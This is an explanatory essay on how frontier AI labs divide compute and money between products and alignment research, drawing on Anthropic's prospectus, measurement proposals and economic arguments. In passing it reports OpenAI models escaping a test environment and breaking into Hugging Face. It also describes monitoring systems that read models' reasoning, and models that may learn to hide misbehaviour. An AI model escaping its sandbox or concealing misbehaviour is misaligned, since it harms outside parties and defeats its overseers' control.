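# How AI labs divide their budgets between near-term products and alignment research

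## What a frontier lab spends its money and compute on

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The five with the most computing power are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Each has to divide limited chips, money and research staff between products that earn revenue soon and research that may never lead to a product. Part of that research is on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and checking that they do.

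The best evidence now of how a lab divides its budget between near-term products and alignment research is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed this prospectus on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Outsiders had long had little beyond leaks and press reports.

### The main terms

Compute, or processing capacity on AI chips, is a frontier developer's largest cost. This usually includes the cost of data centres and electricity as well as the chips. For example, an Amazon campus in Indiana runs chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated the campus's capacity at the end of 2025 at around 500,000 "H100-equivalents", or the computing capacity of that many Nvidia H100 chips.

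A lab uses compute for two basic purposes, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing enormous quantities of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month in 2026 while it improved its protection against theft. Inference is running an existing model, such as when a programmer at a client company asks Claude to fix a bug. Labs also run their models for their own staff, and this internal inference is hard to classify in the accounts.

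Each of these two activities can serve several purposes. Near-term product work is work that a lab expects to earn revenue within about a year, such as serving customers or making an existing Claude model cheaper to run. Capability research aims to make models able to do more, for example by testing a new training method on a small model that won't be released. Alignment research includes deliberately training a model to hide a goal, then testing whether inspection tools can find it. Safety work includes alignment research as well as evaluations, monitoring and safeguards against misuse, such as blocking customers who break the usage rules.

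Spending on "training" or "research" can be near-term product spending. For example, a lab that trains a model for release in four months is doing product work, even though no customer is using the chips.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic amended its prospectus several times before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail the first amendment, which added unaudited third-quarter figures. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, except those for compute, which come from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The half-year figures come from The Indian Express, and the third-quarter compute figure comes from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Operating expenses are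 revenue plus the operating loss.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.59 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.3 | 8.95 | 9.9 |
| Operating expenses | 12.65 | 16.98 | 17.52 |
| Operating loss | 8.06 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Compute as a share of operating expenses | 58% | 53% | 56% |

Compute takes a little over half of operating expenses in every column, while revenue has grown from well below compute spending to nearly twice as much. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives the nine-month totals as $18.8 billion of compute within $34.5 billion of operating expenses, which agrees with the two 2026 columns. Most of the $104 billion net loss over the same nine months is an accounting charge unrelated to running the company. It arose because Anthropic had issued notes that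 investors can convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss in the third, which it attributed mainly to two items. One was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which the third quarter would have been profitable. The other was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs far more than capacity under multi-year contracts. This was about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion in compute spending.

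### One pool of chips

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in its prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The same chip can answer customers in the afternoon and run an experiment at night. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft large minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so once it has signed the contracts, it pays the same rent for a customer's request as for an alignment experiment. When it uses chips for research, it gives up whatever else they would have done.

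The opportunity cost of using chips for research is high at present. Anthropic says in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and took in $16.29 billion, nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on serving. This is an average, and additional customers may bring in less. Cloud platforms that resell Claude also take a share of the revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each revenue dollar after serving costs but only 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. Even so, Anthropic could clearly use the chips a research manager requests to serve paying customers instead.

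The lab can also rent more chips. Where the market has spare capacity, an hour of chip time given to research really costs the lab the short-notice rental rate, which will often be less than the revenue from the lost sale. Anthropic seems to have relied heavily on such rentals, judging by half of its third-quarter bill, but the unmet demand suggests that it couldn't rent enough.

Labs also can't move chips between uses with complete freedom. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, while inference can run at many separate sites. Anthropic uses a mix of Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and its engineers must adapt their software to each design. These minor constraints slow reallocation but don't determine any group's share of the compute.

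### How much goes to paying customers

Tom's Hardware used Anthropic's prospectus to work out how the company divides its compute. Compute for all workloads cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Cost of revenue, the accounting line for running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion, so those customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill. Free access to Claude accounted for up to another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models.

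Anthropic did not publish the 73% figure itself, and it does not disclose how it decides the split. The estimate assumes that cost of revenue consists entirely of compute used to serve customers. If it includes anything else, the customers' share is even lower, which is why Tom's Hardware gives that share as a maximum.

The share of compute that serves customers could be higher than this, because customers also reach Claude through cloud platforms such as Amazon's, and the chips that serve them there may not appear in Anthropic's compute bill. Epoch AI estimated that counting such inference would have raised Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025 by roughly 25%. If the same proportion held in the first half of 2026, translated directly into dollars, and was entirely missing from the accounts, customers would have used about 41% of the enlarged total and everything else about 59%. Even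 under these pessimistic assumptions, most of the compute was not used to serve paying customers. The 73% figure for everything else is a fair estimate for the compute Anthropic pays for, but a less reliable one for all the chips that run its models.

The share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to serving customers has fallen. It was up to 44% in the first half of 2025. A year later, revenue had grown fourteenfold and spending on serving had little more than doubled, while spending on training, research and internal use had grown about fivefold. The share fell partly because each request became cheaper to serve, and probably also because Anthropic was short of chips. Tom's Hardware points out that serving costs would have been higher if Anthropic had had enough chips to meet demand. The split may be different in the third quarter, because the expensive short-term capacity could have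 gone largely to customers.

The 66% figure for Anthropic's compute covers the next commercial model, speculative capability research, alignment experiments and employees using Claude to write software. By the definitions above, a good part of this is near-term product work, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic spends two-thirds of its compute on the long term.

### OpenAI and the others

OpenAI has more compute than Anthropic and has disclosed less about its use. Its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at full capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Press reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2025 at $16 billion, and Greg Brockman, its president, has testified that it would be $50 billion in 2026. Leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close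 to half of those costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarises these accounts from reporting by Ed Zitron that the Financial Times verified.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates give OpenAI's total but don't divide it between research, training and serving. Its estimate for 2024, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, does include a breakdown. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, of which $5 billion went to research and development (including training) and $2 billion to inference. Most of the research compute probably went to experiments and unreleased models, and relatively little to the final training of released models.

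That makes OpenAI's research and training share about 71%, close to Anthropic's 66% in early 2026. The similarity is at most weak evidence of an industry norm, since it involves only two companies in different years. The OpenAI figure is also two years old and based on press reports of spending, and the company's business has changed a great deal since.

Even the totals are uncertain for the remaining three. Google owned around five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's stock, and says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes both outside customers' own projects and business use of Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as content recommendation, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes slightly under half of Google's total. Meta owned about 2.3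 million H100-equivalents. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split Meta's compute evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems, but Meta then shifted sharply towards frontier AI, so that split is probably out of date.

xAI's total is easier to estimate, at 600,000 to 700,000, because most of its chips sat in two sites in Memphis. How xAI, Meta or Google DeepMind divides its compute between training, experiments and serving is a further question on which Epoch AI's estimates are silent, and the alignment portion is more obscure still. xAI does supply the plainest demonstration that chips can change purpose. In 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second, to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

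### Three budgets and three claimants

Money may be Anthropic's least scarce resource. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, against $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share sale then raised $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for the company. A lab in this position can fund an alignment team without much financial strain, but whether the team gets anything done depends on two other allocations.

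Anthropic buys most of its chip capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so apart from short-term rentals, managers can decide this month who uses the chips but not how many there are. Compute is also a large expense relative to staff. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, up about 170% in a year. Third-quarter compute spending came to nearly $1.9 million per employee. Much of that compute served customers, so the figure doesn't measure what each researcher gets, but with spending this high, the number of alignment staff is a poor guide to the resources behind them. Payroll is hard to isolate because the $15.7 billion in operating expenses other than compute over nine months also includes partner fees, marketing and the donation charge.

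Labs also divide the time of their senior researchers, who can judge which experiments are worth the compute. Hiring adds to their number slowly, so time they spend on the next model reduces the time available for alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged this on the day of the listing, in a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces. He wrote that the talent that built the company's models "will need to be directed, even more so than it has already" towards checking that they are safe, but he gave no figure for the shift.

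The staff budget and the chip budget are becoming harder to separate because AI now does some of the staff's work. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the list-price value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use has recently doubled roughly every month. A small chip allocation therefore limits how much an alignment team can use AI assistants, as well as how many experiments it can run.

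It is legally clear who has authority over these decisions, but less clear who makes them in practice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who holds the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. These rules determine who can overrule whom, but management decides how to divide the chips each week. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division also answer to parent companies that need chips for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations.

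Managers at all of these labs must divide resources among customers, capability research and alignment research. An experiment on a model that nobody will release uses chips this quarter and brings any benefit later, if at all, just as an alignment experiment does. But capability research has a commercial case that alignment research mostly lacks. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

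When Anthropic postponed a training run for security reasons, the delay held back capability work and may well have freed chips for customers, who wanted more compute than Anthropic had. Capability work can also gain when the customers' share shrinks. That share fell by about 17 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and all of the difference could have gone to building stronger models.

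## What counts as alignment spending, and how it is measured

Anthropic's accounts don't show safety work separately, but the company estimated safety's share of its research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. It sampled a single week, 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) that week went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% within AI-driven R&D, the part of the research that AI agents drive.

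Both percentages are safety shares, meaning safety work divided by a stated total. To interpret them, readers need to know what the lab counted as safety work and which total it used. Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so a more generous rule would have given a higher share for the same week. Its total was AI R&D compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. Another lab could reasonably make different choices on both and report a very different share for identical experiments.

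### The 12% figure

Some news reports misstated the 12%, which is the share of Anthropic's AI-driven R&D compute that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported it as the share of Anthropic's R&D compute that AI agents used. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". That wording treats the figures as shares of all Anthropic's compute and reduces safety work to one of its parts.

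The two correct percentages limit how much R&D compute AI-driven work could have used. If it used a fraction *s* of all R&D compute, its safety work used 12% × *s* of the total. This can't be more than the 6% that all safety work used, so *s* is at most about one half. If *s* were a quarter, AI-driven safety work would take 3% of R&D compute, and safety would make up 4% of the compute used by the other three-quarters. Safety is therefore a smaller share of human-driven research than of AI-driven research. Large training runs may explain the difference, if Anthropic classes them as human-driven, since they use a great deal of compute and are mostly capability work.

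According to the same post, Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic worked this out from internal records such as Slack messages. The figure is a share of tasks, so it can't be compared with either of the compute figures.

### Converting the 6% into dollars

The prospectus allows a rough conversion to dollars. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute that served neither paying nor free users, or about $229 million a week. Six per cent of that is $14 million. But the sample week fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic's compute bill was running at more than twice the first-half rate and about half of it went on expensive short-term capacity, so the figure for that quarter depends on who used the extra chips.

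| Assumed basis | R&D compute per week | Safety work per week | Safety work at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-half spending | $229 million | $14 million | $0.7 billion |
| Third quarter, with all short-term capacity going to customers and the rest divided as before | $247 million | $15 million | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter, with everything divided as in the first half | $499 million | $30 million | $1.6 billion |

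So the 6% comes to something like $14 million to $30 million a week. This rests on several assumptions:

- All compute that customers didn't use was AI R&D. Some of it probably wasn't, such as sales staff using Claude to write emails, and this makes the estimates too high.
- Cost of revenue and free access consisted entirely of compute. Otherwise the estimates are too low.
- Safety teams paid the average price for chips. If they ran mainly on cheaper long-term capacity, their work cost less.
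- "About 6%" means 6%. A true figure of 5.5% or 6.5% would change every result by about 8%.
- The sample week was typical of the period. A large training run would have lowered the safety share that week, and a gap between training runs would have raised it.
- For the annual rates, both spending and the share stay constant for a year. This is the weakest assumption, given how fast Anthropic's spending has grown.

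The estimates leave out the salaries of safety researchers and anything Anthropic spends on safety outside R&D.

The choice of total affects the result as much as any of these assumptions. If the July share also held in the first half of the year, safety work used about $356 million of compute over those six months. That is 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute, 4% of all its compute, and 2% of its operating expenses.

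### Research that serves both purposes

The numerator, alignment spending, is harder to settle because much research makes models both safer and more capable. A model that follows instructions more reliably is less likely to do something its developer didn't intend, and it is also a better product. Much of the disagreement over what counts as safety work is about how to treat spillovers, which are benefits to a purpose other than the one the research was meant to serve.

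Two proposals from 17 November 2026 aim to slow AI progress by limiting how much compute labs use to improve their models, so they need a rule for which work falls under the limit. Westover and Sheffield, in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), set three requirements for such a rule. First, limiting the compute spent on "capabilities activities", the work the rule covers, should substantially slow progress. Second, the limit should still do so if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape it. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on which activities the rule covers, even if they disagree about how useful each one is for improving models.

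Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield reject this because they want to exempt certain kinds of work:

- **Narrow safety activities** stay outside the limit so that a company can use the compute it has left to improve safety.
- **External access**, or letting people outside the company use its models, spreads power and information about what the models can do.
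- **Narrow product development** is also exempt. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping this exemption, the one for narrow safety activities, or both, if the boundaries proved too hard to judge.

When in doubt, they prefer to count work as a capabilities activity, because they think including work that doesn't speed up AI progress is much more acceptable than leaving out work that does. A company loses some room for useful work if a harmless experiment falls under the limit, but if capability research falls outside it, the company can move its chips there and progress continues as before. They also regard activities that need little compute as negligible, however a company classifies them.

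*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a fuller set of categories. A company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chip designs into a common unit, and classify each job using both AI and human judgement. The percentages below are Dean and Larsen's illustration of the result and don't describe any real lab.

| Category | What it covers | Share of all compute in the example |
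|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | Experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference for these purposes | 64% |
| Serving customers | Use of the company's models through its apps and other software | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | Conversations that the company trains on, directly or after paraphrasing | 2% |
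| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capability R&D | Research with minimal capability spillovers | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use | 7% |

Dean and Larsen also define internal inference, which includes evaluations, coding agents and the practice attempts a model makes during training. They classify the part with significant capability spillovers as capability and the rest as safety.

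The safety share in their example can be calculated in several ways. Non-capability R&D is 4% of all compute and about 6% of R&D compute. Adding the safeguard classifiers doubles the share of all compute to 8%. A share can also rise mainly because the total it is measured against has shrunk. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog edition of the proposal, show the same company after it has moved most of its capability compute to customers. Non-capability R&D has less than tripled as a share of all compute, from 4% to 11%, but its share of R&D compute has risen from about 6% to 37%.

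Dean and Larsen use a stricter rule than Anthropic did in July. They count compute as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also helps safety. Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served both purposes equally, so a project that mainly served safety presumably still counted as safety work even if it also improved capabilities somewhat. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, Anthropic's 6% figure would therefore probably have been the same or lower.

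A strict definition makes sense for limiting capability research, where a loose one could leave a loophole, but it undercounts effort on alignment. A lab could spend heavily on a promising alignment method, and none of that spending would count if the method also improved its products. The strict figure is best read as a minimum that covers only safety research with little prospect of a commercial benefit.

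### Hard cases

The definitions can classify training on human feedback very differently. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and the lab trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer, then adjusts the first model to score well on those predictions. Alignment researchers developed much of the method because nobody can write a formula for everything people want from a model. It also turned programs that only continued text into assistants that people would pay for. If a lab counted all such training as alignment research, it could claim a large part of the work on every commercial model. It is better to count routine use of the method as product work, and to count only research into where it fails as alignment research, such as when an answer is too technical for people to judge. Under the strict rule, even some of that research would count as capability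 work, since a lab could use the results to train better assistants.

Interpretability research is closer to the safety end. It studies what happens inside a model, such as which internal patterns appear when the model gives a deceptive answer. Engineers might use the same findings to build a more efficient model, so a literal reading of "any positive capabilities effects" could exclude it. Dean and Larsen avoid the most extreme version of this reading by allowing minimal spillovers in non-capability R&D. They also think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute to get large capability gains. Many interpretability projects use few chips compared with a training run, so how they are classified hardly affects safety's measured share of compute. It could affect safety's share of staff much more, because many researchers can work with little compute.

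An evaluation for dangerous capabilities tests whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network. The lab needs to see the model's best performance, since a weak result could mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. Running these tests to decide on safeguards is clearly safety work. But a lab can also train a model on the same tasks, and if it does so to improve the model's hacking, at least part of the cost of writing them belongs to capability research. Anyone classifying the spending would have to find out how the lab later used the tests, because the project's name won't show that.

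Security includes protecting models from theft and confining them to isolated computer systems during testing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) groups safety and security research together, in contrast to capabilities research. This is reasonable, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. But a company would protect such a valuable asset even if it cared nothing about safety, so not all security spending is evidence of concern for safety.

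A compute share also leaves out much of the cost of security, as with the training run that Anthropic delayed. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It said that the new safeguards "required substantial engineering work" and that it had "incurred great cost" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Neither the delays nor the engineers' time would count as safety compute. The compute used to investigate the break-in would count, so a lab with more accidents to investigate would appear to do more safety work. Experts told Fortune that the compute for this investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

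#### OpenAI's monitoring

The same question applies on a larger scale to the monitoring system among the new safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system covers all training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, and all inference with Astra, a stronger model. AI monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and classifiers check its internal state. Both pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and if staff can't clear it in another 30 minutes, they stop the run.

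OpenAI put the compute used for monitoring at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". This figure is unrelated to its 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute for alignment research, and it is not 20% of the company's total compute. Forlini instead describes an average 20% added to the compute burden of "aspects of training". These could be different amounts, because in this type of training a model first attempts tasks, which is inference, and the lab then uses more compute to adjust the model based on the results. If the 20% applies only to inference, monitoring adds less than 20% to the compute used for the whole training run.

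The Next Web notes that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it now monitors, so outsiders can't use the 20% figure to calculate the share of total compute spent on safety. If monitored inference made up 10% of a lab's compute before the lab added the monitors, the monitors would use about 2% of the new total. If it made up half, they would use about 9%. The lab could reach that 9%, more than double the 4% of all compute that Anthropic's July figure implies, without running any new alignment experiments.

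Running a monitor is safety work but not research, and its cost grows with the amount of activity it covers. A lab that doubled its training of dangerous models would roughly double its monitoring costs and could report the increase as more safety spending. When comparing product and alignment research budgets, it is better to count monitoring as a cost of building and running the models, and to count research on better monitors separately.

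### Compute, money, staff and publications

Compute is a natural first measure because labs can log its use job by job, but it is a poor measure of work that depends mainly on people. Suppose that 15% of a lab's researchers work on safety and that each uses a third as much compute as a colleague in capability research. Safety then gets less than 6% of the research compute. The lab could truthfully report either number, but readers couldn't tell from either one whether the safety researchers had all the chips they could use or had to wait for them.

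Monitoring, by contrast, uses a lot of computing and little human attention, so counting staff would miss nearly all of it. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags around 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

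With money as the measure, a lab can add chips, salaries and outside contracts together. To calculate the share spent on safety, however, it must decide how to divide shared costs, such as training a model that both safety and capability teams later use for experiments, and whether to value its chips at long-term or short-term prices. Headcount is simpler to measure, but job titles can mislead. An engineer on a product team may spend half the week on safeguards, and someone on an alignment team may spend a month helping to release a model. Records of researchers' time would be more accurate, though tedious to keep.

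Outsiders can count a lab's publications without its cooperation. In January 2026, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covered 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. Finke gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. Finke fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

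The share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic it showed a "very robust downwards trend", and Finke suggested that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. Finke acknowledged that Anthropic's safety research may not have shrunk, since teams working on products such as Claude Code may have begun to publish more. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, which makes any ranking doubtful.

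Comments on a cross-posted version of the count identified more serious problems. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the count missed. A gradual shift of safety posts to that blog could alone have produced the decline. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share. Above all, one commenter argued, the important question is how much of the labs' work on frontier language models concerns safety, and the labs publish little of their work on those models. Frontier labs rarely share research that would help competitors build more capable models, but many still publish safety research, including some that is commercially useful. This makes safety look like a larger part of their research than it is. Because these errors run in both directions and their sizes are unknown, the count is very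 weak evidence of how labs divide their budgets, though it is informative about what they choose to publish.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D, several of which would help to measure a safety share. They consider the number of researchers, the distribution of compute and the "capital share" of R&D spending relatively easy for companies to track. The capital share is the part spent on things like chips rather than salaries, and it should grow as AI takes over more of the research. Records of how researchers spend their time would also be informative but would take more effort. Because companies may regard such data as commercially sensitive, they suggest that governments collect some of it confidentially and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources.

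Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how quickly AI is speeding up safety research and capability research. Companies could test AI systems on both kinds of research task and survey staff about their productivity, or do the much greater work of running randomised trials comparing humans and AI. A safety share measures only what a lab puts in. If AI doubled the output of each capability researcher and raised that of each safety researcher by a tenth, a lab could keep its safety share constant while its safety research fell further behind. Chan and colleagues think something like this could happen, because safety is harder to measure than capability. A lab can often see quickly whether a new training method raises a test score, but when a model stops misbehaving, it may only have learned to hide the misbehaviour.

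## Why commercial incentives pull money towards products

A lab that can't easily tell whether its alignment research has worked will also struggle to make money from it. This difficulty is part of a broader economic argument that a company left to itself will spend less on alignment than the research is worth to everyone it affects. The argument has four parts: a company can't keep most of the benefits of basic research, most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, rivals overtake a company that waits, and investors prefer early returns.

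Economists developed most of these ideas for other industries, and some apply to frontier labs better than others do. Not all of them are reasons to spend on products. Competition pushes labs to use chips for capability research at least as strongly as for serving customers, and alignment research can lose chips to both.

### Benefits the company can't keep

*The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), by the economist Richard Nelson, argues that companies will do less basic research than society needs. Nobody can predict where basic research will prove useful, and a company may pay for a result that matters most in an industry it has never entered. It can't patent a law of nature, so it bears the full cost of the research but profits only from the applications it can develop itself. Nelson expected companies with many product lines to do the most basic research, since a surprising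 result is more likely to suit one of those lines.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow added that knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. Companies also avoid projects that will probably fail, even when a large set of such projects would pay off on average. Arrow expected companies to underinvest most in the most basic research.

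Later evidence on large companies fits this account. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that publishing by company scientists declined in a range of industries from 1980 to 2006. Investors also came to value the companies' scientific research less, though they valued the patents as much as before. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) used patents that cite company papers to track who benefited from the research. It found that companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did.

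A lab loses sales when a rival uses its research to build a better product, but it benefits when a rival uses its alignment research to keep a model under control, because the rival's accident would hurt it too. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Labs therefore have a good reason to publish alignment results, and many do, but they have much less reason to pay for the research, since each lab gets the protection no matter who pays.

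Some alignment research makes money. Training on human feedback made chatbots saleable, and labs will fund more work of that kind without any encouragement. The argument that alignment research is underfunded applies best to work with no prospect of making money, such as developing ways to detect whether a model is hiding a goal it has not yet had a chance to act on.

### Harm that falls on other people

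Suppose that a $500 million research programme would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The company paying for it is worth about $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offering price according to Hindustan Times. A catastrophe would wipe out that value and cost the world one year's output, roughly $110 trillion. Multiplying each loss by 0.01% gives a programme value of about $150 million to the company and $11 billion to the world.

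| | Loss in a catastrophe | Value of the programme | Value per dollar spent | Smallest risk reduction worth $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $1.5 trillion | $150 million | $0.30 | 0.033 percentage points |
| The world | $110 trillion | $11 billion | $22 | 0.00045 percentage points |

The company would turn the programme down, but for the world as a whole it would be worth buying even at more than twenty times the price. The figure of 0.01 percentage points is a guess, since nobody can measure a change that small, but whatever the programme achieves is worth about 73 times as much to the world as to the company. The ratio falls to 55 at the $2 trillion value that Anthropic briefly reached on its first day of trading.

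One year's output is a low estimate of the world's loss. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. At that rate, avoiding a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the US population alone. Working out how much a lab should spend given these figures requires a separate calculation.

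The company's figures in the table may also be too low. Its executives and staff would live through the catastrophe or die in it, like everyone else, and a pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose far more than its stake in one lab. Both groups have reasons to want the programme that don't appear in the company's accounts, but a manager who acts on those reasons is spending shareholders' money for purposes other than increasing the company's value.

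If an AI company is worth more than $1 trillion, an accident that ruined it and did $1 trillion of damage elsewhere would cost its shareholders more than it cost everyone else. A lab therefore has strong commercial reasons to prevent accidents that would embarrass or bankrupt it. Its incentives are too weak when the damage would far exceed the company's value, and alignment researchers worry most about catastrophes of that size.

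#### Liability and regulation

The usual remedy when a company harms others is to make it pay for the harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause. A coalition of advocacy groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

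The threat of a lawsuit can give a lab a reason to prevent harm, but that reason stops growing once the damages exceed the company's value. A court can't collect more than the company owns, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares. In the example above, a bankrupt lab would cover about 1.4% of the loss. For a harm that large, the threat of a lawsuit is no stronger than the threat of losing the business, which the first row of the table already includes.

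Regulators can avoid this limit by acting before harm occurs, for example by forbidding a training run until the lab meets certain conditions. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is much weaker. It commits them to controls and audits but sets no penalties.

### Rivals who don't wait

Labs that take time to be careful also have to consider what competitors will do in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) sets out the best-known model of this, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that there is no disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Otherwise, the winner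 gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower overtakes if winning is worth more, which happens when *s* is more than *d*/*e*. So *d*/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken, up to the maximum of 1.

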